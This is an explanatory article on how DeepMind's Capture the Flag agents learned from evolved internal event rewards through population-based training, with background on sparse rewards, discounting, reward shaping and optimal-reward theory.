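# Learned internal rewards and population-based training in DeepMind's Capture the Flag and simulated soccer agents

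## Why is the result of the match not enough to learn from?

Between 2018 and 2022, DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, trained software agents to play two team games, Capture the Flag (in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena) and simulated soccer. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. A person usually decides what earns reward and how much. DeepMind's researchers instead gave each agent its own reward, made up of points for events such as picking up a flag, and used an evolutionary process to adjust those points across a population of agents according to who won.

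The designers of a game-playing agent want it to win, but rewarding it only for winning failed completely in Capture the Flag. The scheme is a response to that failure, which the arithmetic of a single match largely explains.

### One match, 4,500 decisions

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained their agents in two-against-two matches. Each team has a flag at its base. To score a capture, a player picks up the opposing team's flag by touching it, carries it home and touches their own team's flag. This counts only if their own flag is in place, so a team that has lost its flag must recover it before it can score. Players can also tag opponents, who drop any flag they are carrying and reappear at their own base after a delay. A dropped flag returns to its base at once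 if a defender touches it, but an attacker can pick it up and keep carrying it. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The map layout changes from match to match, so agents cannot rely on memorised routes.

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Fifteen times a second, the Capture the Flag agent receives an 84 by 84 pixel image of the game from the player's viewpoint and responds with one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. It makes 4,500 of these decisions in five minutes. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, here a neural network whose internal numbers change as the agent learns. The agent may receive a reward after an action, and *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the goal of learning as a policy that maximises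 the expected sum of rewards. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the match, usually with later rewards counting for less. Roughly speaking, the learning algorithm makes an action more likely when the return that follows it tends to be better than expected.

Now suppose that the only reward is the result: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The agent then gets feedback on only one of its 4,500 steps. Researchers call such a reward sparse. From a win, the learning algorithm can infer that something went well, but not what. The agent may have spent four minutes running into walls and then made one decisive tag, and the same +1 follows both. Its teammate may have done all the work. Together, the four players make 18,000 decisions that lead to this one result. Working out which of them mattered is the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky raised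 in 1961. Pignatelli and colleagues explain that delay and noise make the problem hard because they make it difficult to tell a lucky outcome from one that good decisions produced.

The result is probably even less useful early in training. An untrained policy acts more or less at random, and a capture takes a long chain of actions in the right order. Two untrained teams will tend to finish without a capture, which means a draw and a reward of 0. The results therefore hardly differ from one another when the agent has most to learn.

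### How discounting shrinks a distant result

Most reinforcement learning algorithms also weight rewards by how soon they come. They multiply a reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ (gamma), once for every step of delay. If r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next step and so on, the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Discounting is useful because it ties each decision mainly to what happens soon afterwards, which keeps out much of the noise from later events.

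Jaderberg and colleagues set γ to 0.99. A reward 100 steps away, just under seven seconds of play, therefore keeps about 37% of its value (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Over one minute, or 900 steps, the factor falls to about 0.0001. Over the full 4,500 steps of the match, it is 0.99⁴⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻²⁰, far below the error in any estimate the network could make, so a win and a loss are worth practically the same at the start.

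*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) defines an agent's horizon as the duration of one step divided by 1 − γ. For Capture the Flag, that gives (1/15) ÷ 0.01, or about 6.7 seconds in a match of 300 seconds. Berner and colleagues built OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019. Their base setting of γ was 0.9993, which gives a horizon of about 180 seconds in games that last around 45 minutes. An already skilled agent improved further when they resumed its training with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes, so training with long horizons is possible in principle.

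Setting γ to 1 would remove the shrinkage, but every one of the 4,500 decisions in a match would then have the same return, whether it was good or bad, and the algorithm would need a great many matches to average out the effects of chance.

An agent trained on match results alone did not learn. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's public account of the project, plots skill over up to 450,000 training matches, and this agent stays close to the level of random play. The comparison does not include a results-only agent with a larger discount factor, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from the reward's delay and how much from its scarcity.

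### Shaping rewards and why they are hard to choose

The usual remedy is a shaping reward, an extra and more frequent reward that makes learning easier. Quake III's points can serve as shaping rewards. By default, a player gets 6 points for capturing a flag, 2 for tagging an opponent who is carrying one, and 1 each for picking up a flag, returning their own or tagging any other opponent. An agent that DeepMind trained on these default points learned, but its skill levelled off below that of strong human players.

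Someone still has to choose how many points each event is worth, and the effect of those points depends on other settings, such as the discount factor γ. With γ at 0.99, a 6-point capture 12 seconds (180 steps) away is worth 6 × 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 1 point, which is the same as tagging the nearest opponent right now. Whether an agent trained on these points runs for the flag or chases opponents can therefore depend as much on the discount factor as on the points, and the choice that earns more points may not win more matches.

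In a much-cited 1998 case, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal instead rode in a loop, repeatedly collecting its shaping reward. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that lack a particular mathematical form.

In practice, people mostly choose the numbers by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that in all eight driving publications whose authors described their process, the researchers tuned the reward by hand until the agent behaved acceptably.

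Booth and colleagues also tested how well experts write rewards by asking 30 of them to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward has only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Yet 53% of the experts wrote a reward that failed to encode the task, so the policy earning the most reward was not the one they intended. And 68% overfitted their reward, tailoring it to the learning algorithm and settings they were using. Part of the problem was that experts treated the reward as a score for how good each situation is. The algorithm adds rewards up over time, so a small reward for a tolerable situation can outweigh the goal if the agent collects it at every step.

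Capture the Flag has more numbers to set than the grid world, and each attempt takes far more computation to test. Researchers now often have language models write and revise the reward, but the difficulty remains. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares such methods, describes a trade-off between rewards that are easy to learn from and rewards that match what the designer meant. Most of the rewards the language models write are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the coefficients.

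Hand-chosen rewards can still work. Berner and colleagues wrote theirs at the start of the Dota 2 project, based on what team members knew about the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. They considered the extra signals important for successful training. Their first guess turned out well, but the experts in the grid world show that neither familiarity with a task nor its simplicity guarantees a good guess.

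### Opponents and a measure of skill

In self-play, an agent learns a competitive game by playing copies of its own policy, so its opponents improve as fast as it does. OpenAI Five learned this way, playing its latest policy in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%, according to Berner and colleagues. Jaderberg and colleagues object that self-play can be unstable, and they trained a population of different agents that play with and against one another. Training a population also allows agents to be ranked by their results. A policy that plays only its current self wins half of all decided matches however good it becomes, so its results can't show progress.

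For the ranking DeepMind used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every player has a number, and the difference D between two players' numbers gives the chance that the higher-rated one wins:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's chance to 64%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%. A computer finds the ratings that make the observed results most probable. Only the differences between ratings matter, so the researchers fixed one scripted opponent at 1,000 and set the other ratings relative to it.

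For teams, Jaderberg and colleagues add up the members' ratings. If two copies of one agent face two copies of another that is rated 100 points lower, D is 200 and the stronger pair should win 76% of the time. Adding the ratings is an assumption that matters in a team game, because it cannot account for two players who are worth more together than their separate ratings imply.

### Population-based training

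The remaining ingredient, population-based training, was developed to choose hyperparameters, the settings that a neural network's learning process does not itself determine. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network. Poor hyperparameters can ruin a training run. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to find good ones during training. Jaderberg (2017) explained in the accompanying post, *Population based training of neural networks*, that the alternative of tuning by hand can take weeks or months because each attempt builds on the outcome of the last. Random search, another alternative, runs many attempts side by side and wastes much of the computing on bad settings.

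Population-based training starts like random search, with many networks learning in parallel under different hyperparameters. It periodically evaluates them and replaces the parameters and hyperparameters of a poorly performing network with those of a better one. It then perturbs the copied hyperparameters, for instance by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and continues training. One version replaces a network in the bottom fifth of the population with a copy of one drawn at random from the top fifth. The hyperparameters can change during training, and because no network restarts, the whole search takes about as long as one training run. However, the method greedily favours whatever performs best at the moment, and small populations can get stuck.

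The measure that decides which network copies which can differ from the quantity the networks train on. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem. The true score is 1.2 − (x² + y²), which is highest when x and y are both 0, but the learners can only maximize a substitute, 1.2 − (ax² + by²), whose weights a and b are hyperparameters. Two learners start at x = y = 0.9. With weights of 1 and 0, one learner brings x down to 0 but leaves y at 0.9, so its true score stops at about 0.4. With weights of 0 and 1, the other brings y down to 0 but leaves x at 0.9. If the learner with the lower true score regularly copies the other's solution and slightly changes its a and b, the pair reaches the optimum.

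Most of the gain in this example came from copying, and perturbation added only a little. In a test on three-dimensional navigation and puzzle levels, combining copying with hyperparameter tuning worked best, but copying alone also helped. A population can therefore succeed even if its evolved settings are not the main reason.

In Capture the Flag, the toy problem's weights a and b become the points for flags and tags, and the true score becomes winning. In 2018, Jaderberg and colleagues proposed giving each agent an internal reward, computed from game events with the agent's own reward weights. In an inner loop, reinforcement learning trains the policy on this internal reward. In a slower outer loop, population-based training copies the agents that win more and alters their reward weights along with other settings. A single result comes too late to guide 4,500 separate decisions, but the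 outer loop only requires a comparison of two agents, and the results of many matches can show which is stronger.

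## How did the Capture the Flag agents evolve their own rewards?

Jaderberg and colleagues trained a population of 30 agents, which they called FTW, short for "For The Win". The agents shared one network design but started with different reward weights and different values for eight other settings, such as the learning rate. Each agent played about 450,000 matches, which would take a person more than four years without a break. Reinforcement learning adjusted the agents' policies throughout, while evolution could change an agent's reward weights at most once every 1,000 matches.

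### Two objectives

The game sends each agent a signal when certain events occur, such as the capture of a flag. Write ρₜ (rho) for the signal at step t, and w for the agent's own table of reward weights, which converts the signal into a reward. The inner loop searches for the policy π that maximises

J_inner(π | w) = E[w(ρ₀) + γw(ρ₁) + γ²w(ρ₂) + …]

The E is an average over matches, which vary in map, teammates and opponents. Apart from the table w, this is the expected discounted return, the usual objective in reinforcement learning. The inner loop adjusts the numbers inside the policy's neural network but does not change the table.

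The outer loop adjusts the table. Its objective is

J_outer(w, φ) = P(the agent's team wins)

where φ (phi) stands for the agent's hyperparameters. The rules of the game contain neither w nor φ, so both can affect the result only by changing the policy. Suppose the weight for picking up a flag rises. The inner loop then reinforces the actions that lead to pickups more strongly, the policy goes for the flag more often, and the team wins more or fewer matches as a result. The definition settles draws at random, so a draw counts as half a win.

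The agents needed both objectives. Match results come too rarely to train a policy, but they can rank the agents because a win means the same for all 30. Internal rewards cannot rank them because every agent has its own scale. If one agent's weights are all ten times another's, it collects ten times the reward for the same play, so an outer loop that selected for internal reward would favor large weights.

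Strictly, J_outer measures the policy that results from fully optimising J_inner for a given reward table, so testing even one table would take a whole training run. The researchers therefore used population-based training, which compares agents while they are still learning. This method also works without a gradient, which is unavailable here because nobody can write down how the chance of winning depends on whether a pickup earns 1 or 2.

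### Thirteen events

The table w has 13 entries, one for each event the game reports. The researchers decided in advance whether each event should count for or against an agent. The last column gives Quake III's default points, which the researchers used as the hand-chosen reward for comparison agents.

| Event | Sign of the internal reward | Default Quake points |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent tags the player, who is carrying the flag | − | 0 |
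| An opponent tags the player, who is not carrying the flag | − | 0 |
| The player captures the flag | + | 6 |
| The player picks up the flag | + | 1 |
| The player returns their own team's flag | + | 1 |
| A teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| A teammate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| A teammate returns their own team's flag | + | 0 |
| The player tags an opponent who is carrying the flag | + | 2 |
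| The player tags an opponent who is not carrying the flag | + | 1 |
| The opponents capture the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents pick up the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents return their own flag | − | 0 |

When a player captures the flag, all four players receive a signal. The scorer, the teammate and the two opponents each look up its value in their own table, so the same capture can be worth 3 to one player and −0.4 to another. When a player tags an opponent, only those two players receive a signal.

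The default points give zero for seven of the 13 events and include no penalties, which matters most for defence. For example, a player might be chasing an opponent who is carrying the flag and is about five seconds from scoring. Under the default points, a successful tag earns 2, and the player loses nothing if the opponent scores. An agent's own table might also give 2 for the tag but −4 for a capture by the opponents. Five seconds are 75 steps, and with a discount of 0.99 per step, the −4 is multiplied by 0.99⁷⁵, or about 0.47, which makes it a loss of about 1.9 at the time of the decision. Stopping the carrier is then worth about 3.9, nearly twice as much as under the default points. An agent trained on the default points can still learn to defend, since tagging carriers and returning flags both earn points.

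Winning is not one of the 13 events, so the match result influences an FTW agent only through the outer loop. The reward for an event also doesn't depend on the time left or the score. A pickup earns the same in the last second as in the first minute, whether the team is three captures ahead or three behind. A human player who is leading near the end might stay at home and defend, but an FTW agent's reward gives it no direct reason to do so.

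### Random starting weights

Each agent began with weights of random size. The researchers multiplied the sign in the table, +1 or −1, by a number ε (epsilon) drawn from a log-uniform distribution between 0.1 and 10. In this distribution, ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio are equally likely, so a draw is as likely to fall between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 5 and 10, and half of all draws fall below 1. A uniform distribution over the same range would put about 91% of draws above 1 and would rarely produce small weights.

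The published formula does not make clear whether ε is drawn once per agent or separately for each event. If it is drawn once, all 13 events start out equally important, and the agents differ only in the overall size of their rewards. If it is drawn for each event, the 30 agents start with different priorities. One might begin with 8 for a pickup and 0.2 for a capture, and another with the reverse. Jaderberg and colleagues report that picking up the flag had a large relative weight early in training. That fits separate draws better, because the small changes made by evolution would have needed time to produce such a difference.

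The overall size of the weights can also affect learning. Besides reward, the training objective includes a term that encourages the policy to keep its actions varied, and this term does not grow with the rewards. It therefore has relatively more influence on an agent whose weights are all near 0.1 than on one whose weights are all near 10, even if the weights are in the same proportions.

### The network and the inner loop

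The FTW agent's network condenses each image into a list of numbers. Two recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, then process the result at different speeds. The fast one updates at every step, 15 times a second. The slow one updates once every 5 to 20 steps, or about every 0.3 to 1.3 seconds. The outer loop tunes this interval along with other settings.

The slow and fast networks share a set of internal variables that the agent uses to choose its actions. The slow network forecasts these variables for the next several steps, and the fast network sets their actual values using the newest image. Training penalises departures from the forecast, so the fast network learns to depart from it only when the new information improves the return enough to outweigh the penalty. This design is meant to keep the agent's actions coherent over a second or so. Adding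 a third, even slower layer made little difference. The agent also has an external memory that it can write to and read from later in the match, which is useful on a map it has never seen before.

The network receives the image, the agent's last action and its last internal reward, but not the list of events or the table. The policy receives a capture as a number that follows certain images and actions, and the agent has to learn from experience what tends to produce that number. The network also outputs a running estimate of future return, which the inner loop uses as the baseline for whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

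Two further training tasks, borrowed from an earlier DeepMind agent called UNREAL, help the network learn to interpret images. The network predicts upcoming rewards from short sequences of observations, and it learns which actions change the pixels on the screen. Both tasks give it something to learn during long stretches without events.

The training system ran 1,920 matches in parallel. Every 100 steps, it sent each player's observations, actions and rewards to a separate process that trained that agent. The process updated the agent's network each time it had received 32 of these 100-step segments. Each agent played two billion steps in total, enough for about 625,000 updates. Because matches continued during updates, some of the experience came from a slightly older version of the policy, and the algorithm corrected for that.

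### Choosing who plays whom

Each match begins with a choice of map. The researchers ran separate experiments on indoor mazes and outdoor landscapes. For the mazes, a program generated a new layout each time, and for the landscapes it picked one from a stock of 1,000. It then drew one agent at random from the population and added three more, favouring those of similar skill. If p is the estimated chance that the first agent beats a candidate, the candidate's chance of selection is proportional to

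exp(−18(p − 0.5)²)

A candidate's chance of joining the match follows a bell curve centred on an even match, with a standard deviation of one sixth. A candidate that the first agent would beat 70% of the time is about half as likely to join as an equally strong one, and a candidate that it would beat 90% of the time is about 6% as likely. Finally, the program divided the four agents into two teams at random.

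Jaderberg and colleagues give two reasons for this arrangement. A match with an uncertain outcome provides a more useful learning signal than one whose winner is obvious from the start. The random draw also means that each agent plays with and against different agents, so a policy that works with only one partner does poorly overall.

The results of these training matches also supply the Elo ratings that the outer loop uses. The outer loop compares agents A and B as if two copies of A were playing two copies of B. Because teammates' ratings add up, each point of difference counts twice, which in effect halves the 400 in the Elo formula to 200. A 74-point lead would give a single chess player a 60% chance of winning, but a team of two such players would have a 147-point lead and a 70% chance.

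Training never includes a match between two copies of A and two copies of B, because the program always draws four different agents. The outer loop therefore bases its decisions on an estimate for a line-up that has never played. If an agent plays well beside different partners but gets in the way of a copy of itself, the ratings do not reflect this. Testing such line-ups would have required extra matches just for evaluation, whereas this method calculates ratings from matches the agents play anyway.

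### When one agent replaces another

The training system periodically compares each agent with another from the population. If the gap in strength meets a certain condition, the system copies the stronger agent's policy, reward table and hyperparameters to the weaker one.

The published condition is hard to interpret. According to Jaderberg and colleagues, the losing agent copies the better one if the estimated win probability "of an agent" is less than 70%. Taken literally, this would make copying almost automatic. Two agents with equal chances are both below 70%, so one would overwrite the other on the strength of a tiny difference in rating. A comparison would leave both agents unchanged only if the first agent had at least a 70% chance of winning, and that is precisely when the second has most to gain from copying. The more sensible reading is that copying happens when the stronger agent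 would win at least 70% of the time and the weaker one at most 30%. On that reading, the threshold is a gap of about 74 Elo points per player:

200 × log₁₀(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 74

In DeepMind's public account, Jaderberg and colleagues report that the FTW agents' ratings rose from around 500, the level of random play, to nearly 1,600 over training. A gap of 74 is about one fifteenth of that rise.

DeepMind's later work on soccer states its replacement rule more clearly. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) replaced an agent when its expected win rate against another fell below 47%. Under the Capture the Flag formula, that would be a gap of only about 10 points per player. At least one DeepMind project therefore copied agents when the margin was slim, so frequent copying in Capture the Flag can't be ruled out.

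The two readings imply rather different populations. If copying requires a 74-point rating gap, agents of similar strength can coexist for a long time with different policies and rewards, and chance fluctuations in the ratings seldom cause one agent to replace another. If nearly every comparison leads to copying, one successful agent's descendants can take over quickly, and luck has more influence on which agent that is.

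Unlike offspring in biological evolution, which inherit genes and have to learn for themselves, a copied agent inherits its parent's learned skill, so it plays as well as its parent from its first match. Trying a slightly different reward table therefore sets training back little. But inheriting everything at once also makes it hard to tell why a table spread. A winning agent's table spreads whether the agent won because of its reward weights, a better learning rate, or a useful tactic that its policy happened to discover early.

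The outer loop also cannot combine good features from different agents. If one agent has a good weight for tagging and another has a good weight for captures, a single copying step cannot bring the two together, because each table comes from only one parent. In a 2017 talk on population-based training, Jaderberg and colleagues listed this kind of mixing, called crossover, as one of the improvements still to be made.

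### How much could evolution change?

After copying, each inherited value has a 5% chance of changing by 20%, either up or down. The exception is the slow network's interval, for which the system draws a new value at random. With 13 reward weights, a copy has a 51% chance (0.95¹³) of keeping its parent's reward table unchanged.

This method is more limited than the general form of population-based training that Jaderberg and colleagues describe, which also allows a weight to be redrawn from its starting distribution. A redraw can take a weight from 0.2 to 8 in one step, a jump that the reward weights in Capture the Flag could not make.

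After each round of changes, the agent must play 1,000 matches before the next round, a wait the researchers call burn-in. A new reward table does not change the policy at the moment of copying. The policy still reflects the parent's rewards, and the network still estimates future return in the parent's units. Over 1,000 matches, the agent takes 4.5 million steps and receives about 1,400 updates, which gives the new reward weights some time to alter its play before the next comparison.

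The burn-in also limits how much evolution can change the rewards. In 450,000 matches, one line of descent can go through at most 450 rounds of copying and changing. With a 5% chance of changing in each round, each weight changes about 22 times. This calculation assumes that other agents cannot copy an agent during its burn-in, which would allow faster changes. Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude such copying in soccer, but the Capture the Flag procedure does not specify whether it is allowed.

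The actual number of changes was probably well below 22. An agent changes its table only when it loses a comparison by a large enough margin, and an agent near the top of the ranking may go tens of thousands of matches without losing such a comparison. If a line of descent went through a tenth of the possible rounds, each of its weights would have changed only about twice during training.

These small steps compound. Four upward steps roughly double a weight (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), and three downward steps roughly halve it (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). One step up and one step down leave a weight at 96% of its original value (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96), so weights tend to shrink slightly when selection plays no part. After 11 steps up and 11 down, a weight is at 64% of its original value.

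Suppose a weight changes 22 times and has no influence on winning. To at least double, it needs 14 or more upward steps, which has a probability of about 14%. With 13 weights in the table, one or two would on average double by chance in a line of descent that changes at the maximum rate. Jaderberg and colleagues report increases of about this size for two of the weights they plot. Selection may well have caused those increases, but their size alone doesn't establish that. Stronger evidence would be several independent populations moving in the same direction, or a direct test of the changed weights.

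The starting weights may have contributed more variety than the later mutations. If each event's weight was drawn separately at random, the largest possible starting weight was 100 times the smallest, and evolution could select among 30 complete tables of weights from the first comparison onwards. A weight would need about 25 upward mutations and no downward ones to cover the same range. Evolution may therefore have worked largely by selecting a good table early and then adjusting it modestly.

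### What people still decided

The system changes a weight by multiplying it by 1.2 or 0.8, so the weight can never change sign or reach zero, although ten downward steps shrink it to about a tenth of its starting size. If the researchers had given an event the wrong sign, evolution could have reduced the damage by shrinking the weight but could not have corrected the sign.

It's obvious whether most of the 13 events should be rewarded or penalized, but there are exceptions even in Capture the Flag. A tagged player reappears at their own base, which might occasionally help a defender who has strayed too far get home quickly. In the table, the penalty for being tagged can shrink almost to zero, but it can't become a reward. In a less familiar task, a designer may not know in advance which events to reward and which to penalize.

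DeepMind's public account says that the agents had to learn everything from a single signal per match, whether their team won. This is true of the outer loop, but the inner loop had considerably more help. People had chosen 13 events that matter in Capture the Flag and decided which were desirable. They also fixed the discount factor at 0.99, so evolution could change how much a capture was worth but not how steeply that value was discounted over time. In the later soccer work, the outer loop adjusted discount factors as well.

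Evolution still had to set the sizes of the 13 weights and the eight learning settings, which is a large search. The table also leaves much for the policy to learn. It has no entry for guarding the base, following a teammate or waiting beside the opponents' empty flag stand, but the FTW agents learned to do all three.

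## Why should training on a substitute reward lead to winning?

An FTW agent learns from weighted rewards for 13 events, none of which is winning. More training makes the agent better at earning those rewards, which helps it win only if they favour winning. In 1999, Ng and colleagues identified a kind of extra reward that never changes which policy is best. A decade later, researchers at the universities of Michigan and Massachusetts dropped that requirement and judged a reward by how well an agent did after training on it. Capture the Flag training follows the later approach. No theorem guarantees that its rewards favour winning, so it relies on the outer loop to remove those that don't.

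### Bonuses that cannot change the best policy

Suppose an agent has a reward for its real task, and a designer wants to add a bonus to guide it. In potential-based shaping, the method that Ng and colleagues proposed, the designer gives every state s of the environment a number Φ(s), its potential. The potential might estimate how close the agent is to its goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the bonus is

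F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when the potential rises and pays when it falls.

A simplified version of the circling bicycle shows why the penalty for moving away from the goal matters. Each step gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 only for steps towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives -1. A rider can then go back and forth forever, gaining 1 per round trip. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward still gives 2, but a step back gives -4. A round trip then gives -2, the same as without any bonus.

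The same cancellation happens on every route. Over n steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

because each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That depends on where the agent started and not on what it did. The bonus therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

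Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any change other than potential-based shaping can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore has no other safe choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this result by describing the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies. In games with several players, each player's best policy depends on what the others do. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu and colleagues, 2011) proves that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of these games unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

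The bonus can still make learning much faster. If the potential of each state equals the best return the agent could get from there, the agent can choose the right action by comparing immediate rewards alone. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, the bonus has the same effect as using the potentials as the agent's initial estimates of future return. Designing a good potential therefore requires a fair idea of how valuable each state is, which is much of what the agent has to learn. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler shaping rewards that lack the guarantee.

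### Why a table of event weights has no guarantee

The 1999 theorem guarantees that adding potential-based bonuses to a real reward does not change which policies are optimal, but an FTW agent's reward does not include the match result. If all 13 weights were potential-based, the bonuses would add up to the same total whatever the agent did, and it would have nothing to learn. The agent can learn only if the weights give some policies a higher total than others, and nothing in their form ensures that the policies with higher totals are the ones that win.

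Individual weights can also mislead, because an event table rewards picking up the flag regardless of what follows. A potential-based version of this reward would assign a potential of 1 to carrying the flag, so the agent would gain about 1 when it picked the flag up and have about 1 deducted when it lost it.

Here is an invented example. In one match, a raider picks up the flag ten times but captures it only once. In another, a more careful player picks it up four times and captures it three times. If the opponents score twice in each match and the teammates never score, the raider's team loses 2–1 and the careful player's team wins 3–2. Let a pick-up be worth p and a capture c. The raider earns 10p + c and the careful player earns 4p + 3c, so the raider earns more whenever

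6p > 2c, or p > c/3

With Quake's default points, a pick-up is worth a sixth of a capture, and the careful player leads by 22 points to 16. If a pick-up were worth half a capture, say 3 points to a capture's 6, the raider would lead by 36 to 30, and the inner loop would reinforce the raider's play even though it loses the game.

The FTW table also has a penalty for being tagged while carrying the flag, which can offset the pick-up reward when the carrier loses the flag. Suppose the raider lost the flag nine times and the careful player once, always because an opponent tagged them. If all three weights have size 1, the raider's total falls to 2 and the careful player's to 6. But each weight evolves separately, so nothing keeps the penalty in proportion to the pick-up reward. If the researchers drew the starting weights separately for each event, about a third of the starting tables would still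 give the raider the higher total. Without the penalty, the share would be about 71%.

Even a table that counted only captures would differ from the match result. A team that wins 60% of its matches by one capture and loses the rest by three finishes 0.6 captures behind on average. A reward of +1 for each capture and −1 for each capture by the opponents would therefore rank it below a team that draws every match, while the outer loop, which counts a draw as half a win, would rank it higher.

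### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, approached the problem from the other end. They start with an agent, a range of environments it might face, a set of candidate rewards and a fitness function, which scores everything the agent does in its lifetime. The optimal reward is the candidate that produces the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it:

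r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the agent's whole history, including its early mistakes, and F is now the fitness function. The candidates don't have to resemble F. In Capture the Flag, the candidates are the possible event tables and fitness is winning. Jaderberg and colleagues cite this work as a source for the idea of an internal reward.

The food-and-water grid world that Booth and colleagues later gave to experts comes from this paper. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Fitness counts only the steps without hunger, yet every reward that beat the best of those that ignored thirst included a penalty for thirst. When the penalty was too large, the agent avoided thirst but ate too seldom.

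In a second experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food, but the boxes held none during the first half of its life. The best reward function rewarded the agent for opening them anyway. When food appeared, this agent could get it immediately, while an agent rewarded only for eating still had to learn to open boxes for food. Similarly, a new Capture the Flag agent can learn to pick up flags long before it can win.

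*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) argues that a designer should sometimes train an agent on something other than the designer's own goal. Real agents have limited foresight, memory and computing power, and a different reward can make up for some of these limits.

They tested the idea on a simulated bird that looks for worms in a three-by-three grid. Each row is a dead-end corridor, and one worm lies at the end of one of them. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, but the bird can see a worm only when standing on it and doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked. It plans using a model of the world that it learns from experience, and that model can't predict where the worm is.

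Sorg and colleagues compared the designer's reward, which is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise, with weighted sums of two components. One rewards eating, and the other rewards actions that the bird has not recently taken in its current location. They searched for the weights that led the bird to eat the most worms.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Trained on the designer's reward | 0.0086 |
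| Moving at random | 6.0 |
| Trained on the best internal reward | 74.5 |
| Able to keep track of where it has looked | 115.3 |

The bird trained on exactly what the designer wanted ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, far fewer than a bird moving at random. The best internal reward gave novelty almost seven times the weight of eating. It led the bird to move through the corridors systematically, which partly made up for its lack of memory.

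How much a substitute reward helps depends on how limited the agent is. In a companion experiment, the bird could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. No route to a worm took more than eight steps. A bird that could plan eight steps ahead did best on the designer's own reward, and a bird that could not plan at all acted at random whatever its reward. Between these extremes, a different reward helped greatly. Sorg and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that an agent without limits never needs a substitute.

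An FTW agent fits this account. The result of a match lies far beyond its seven-second horizon, but a pick-up or a tag is often within it, so rewarding those events partly makes up for the agent's limited foresight. A good reward table therefore depends on the learner. A network with a better memory or a longer horizon might do best with different weights, so the evolved table is not a general measure of what each event is worth in Capture the Flag.

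Finding an optimal reward is a separate difficulty. Singh and colleagues could test every candidate because their worlds were tiny. Defining an optimal reward does not guarantee that 30 evolving agents will find one, or even come close.

### Separate rewards in a team

*Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2012) tested whether teammates do better with individual rewards than with the same reward, even though they all share the same result. The agents planned with limited computing time. Each agent's reward was the shared team reward plus a component that made it seek out or avoid places it had not visited recently, depending on a single weight that the agent could adjust.

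In one game, two agents have to gather food that keeps moving and repair a shelter that keeps breaking. Typically, one agent learned to value unfamiliar places and went looking for food, while the other learned to give them a weight near zero and stayed by the shelter. Pairs with separate learned rewards did slightly better than pairs with a common one, and both did far better than pairs trained on the team reward alone. In another game, where two agents corner a prey and have no distinct roles, a common learned reward worked better than separate ones.

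Searching for a reward uses computing time that an agent could otherwise spend on planning, so Liu, Singh and colleagues compared teams given equal computing time per decision. The teams that learned rewards still performed better. This is stronger evidence than showing that a better reward exists, but it comes from two small grid worlds in which the agents already knew how the environment worked.

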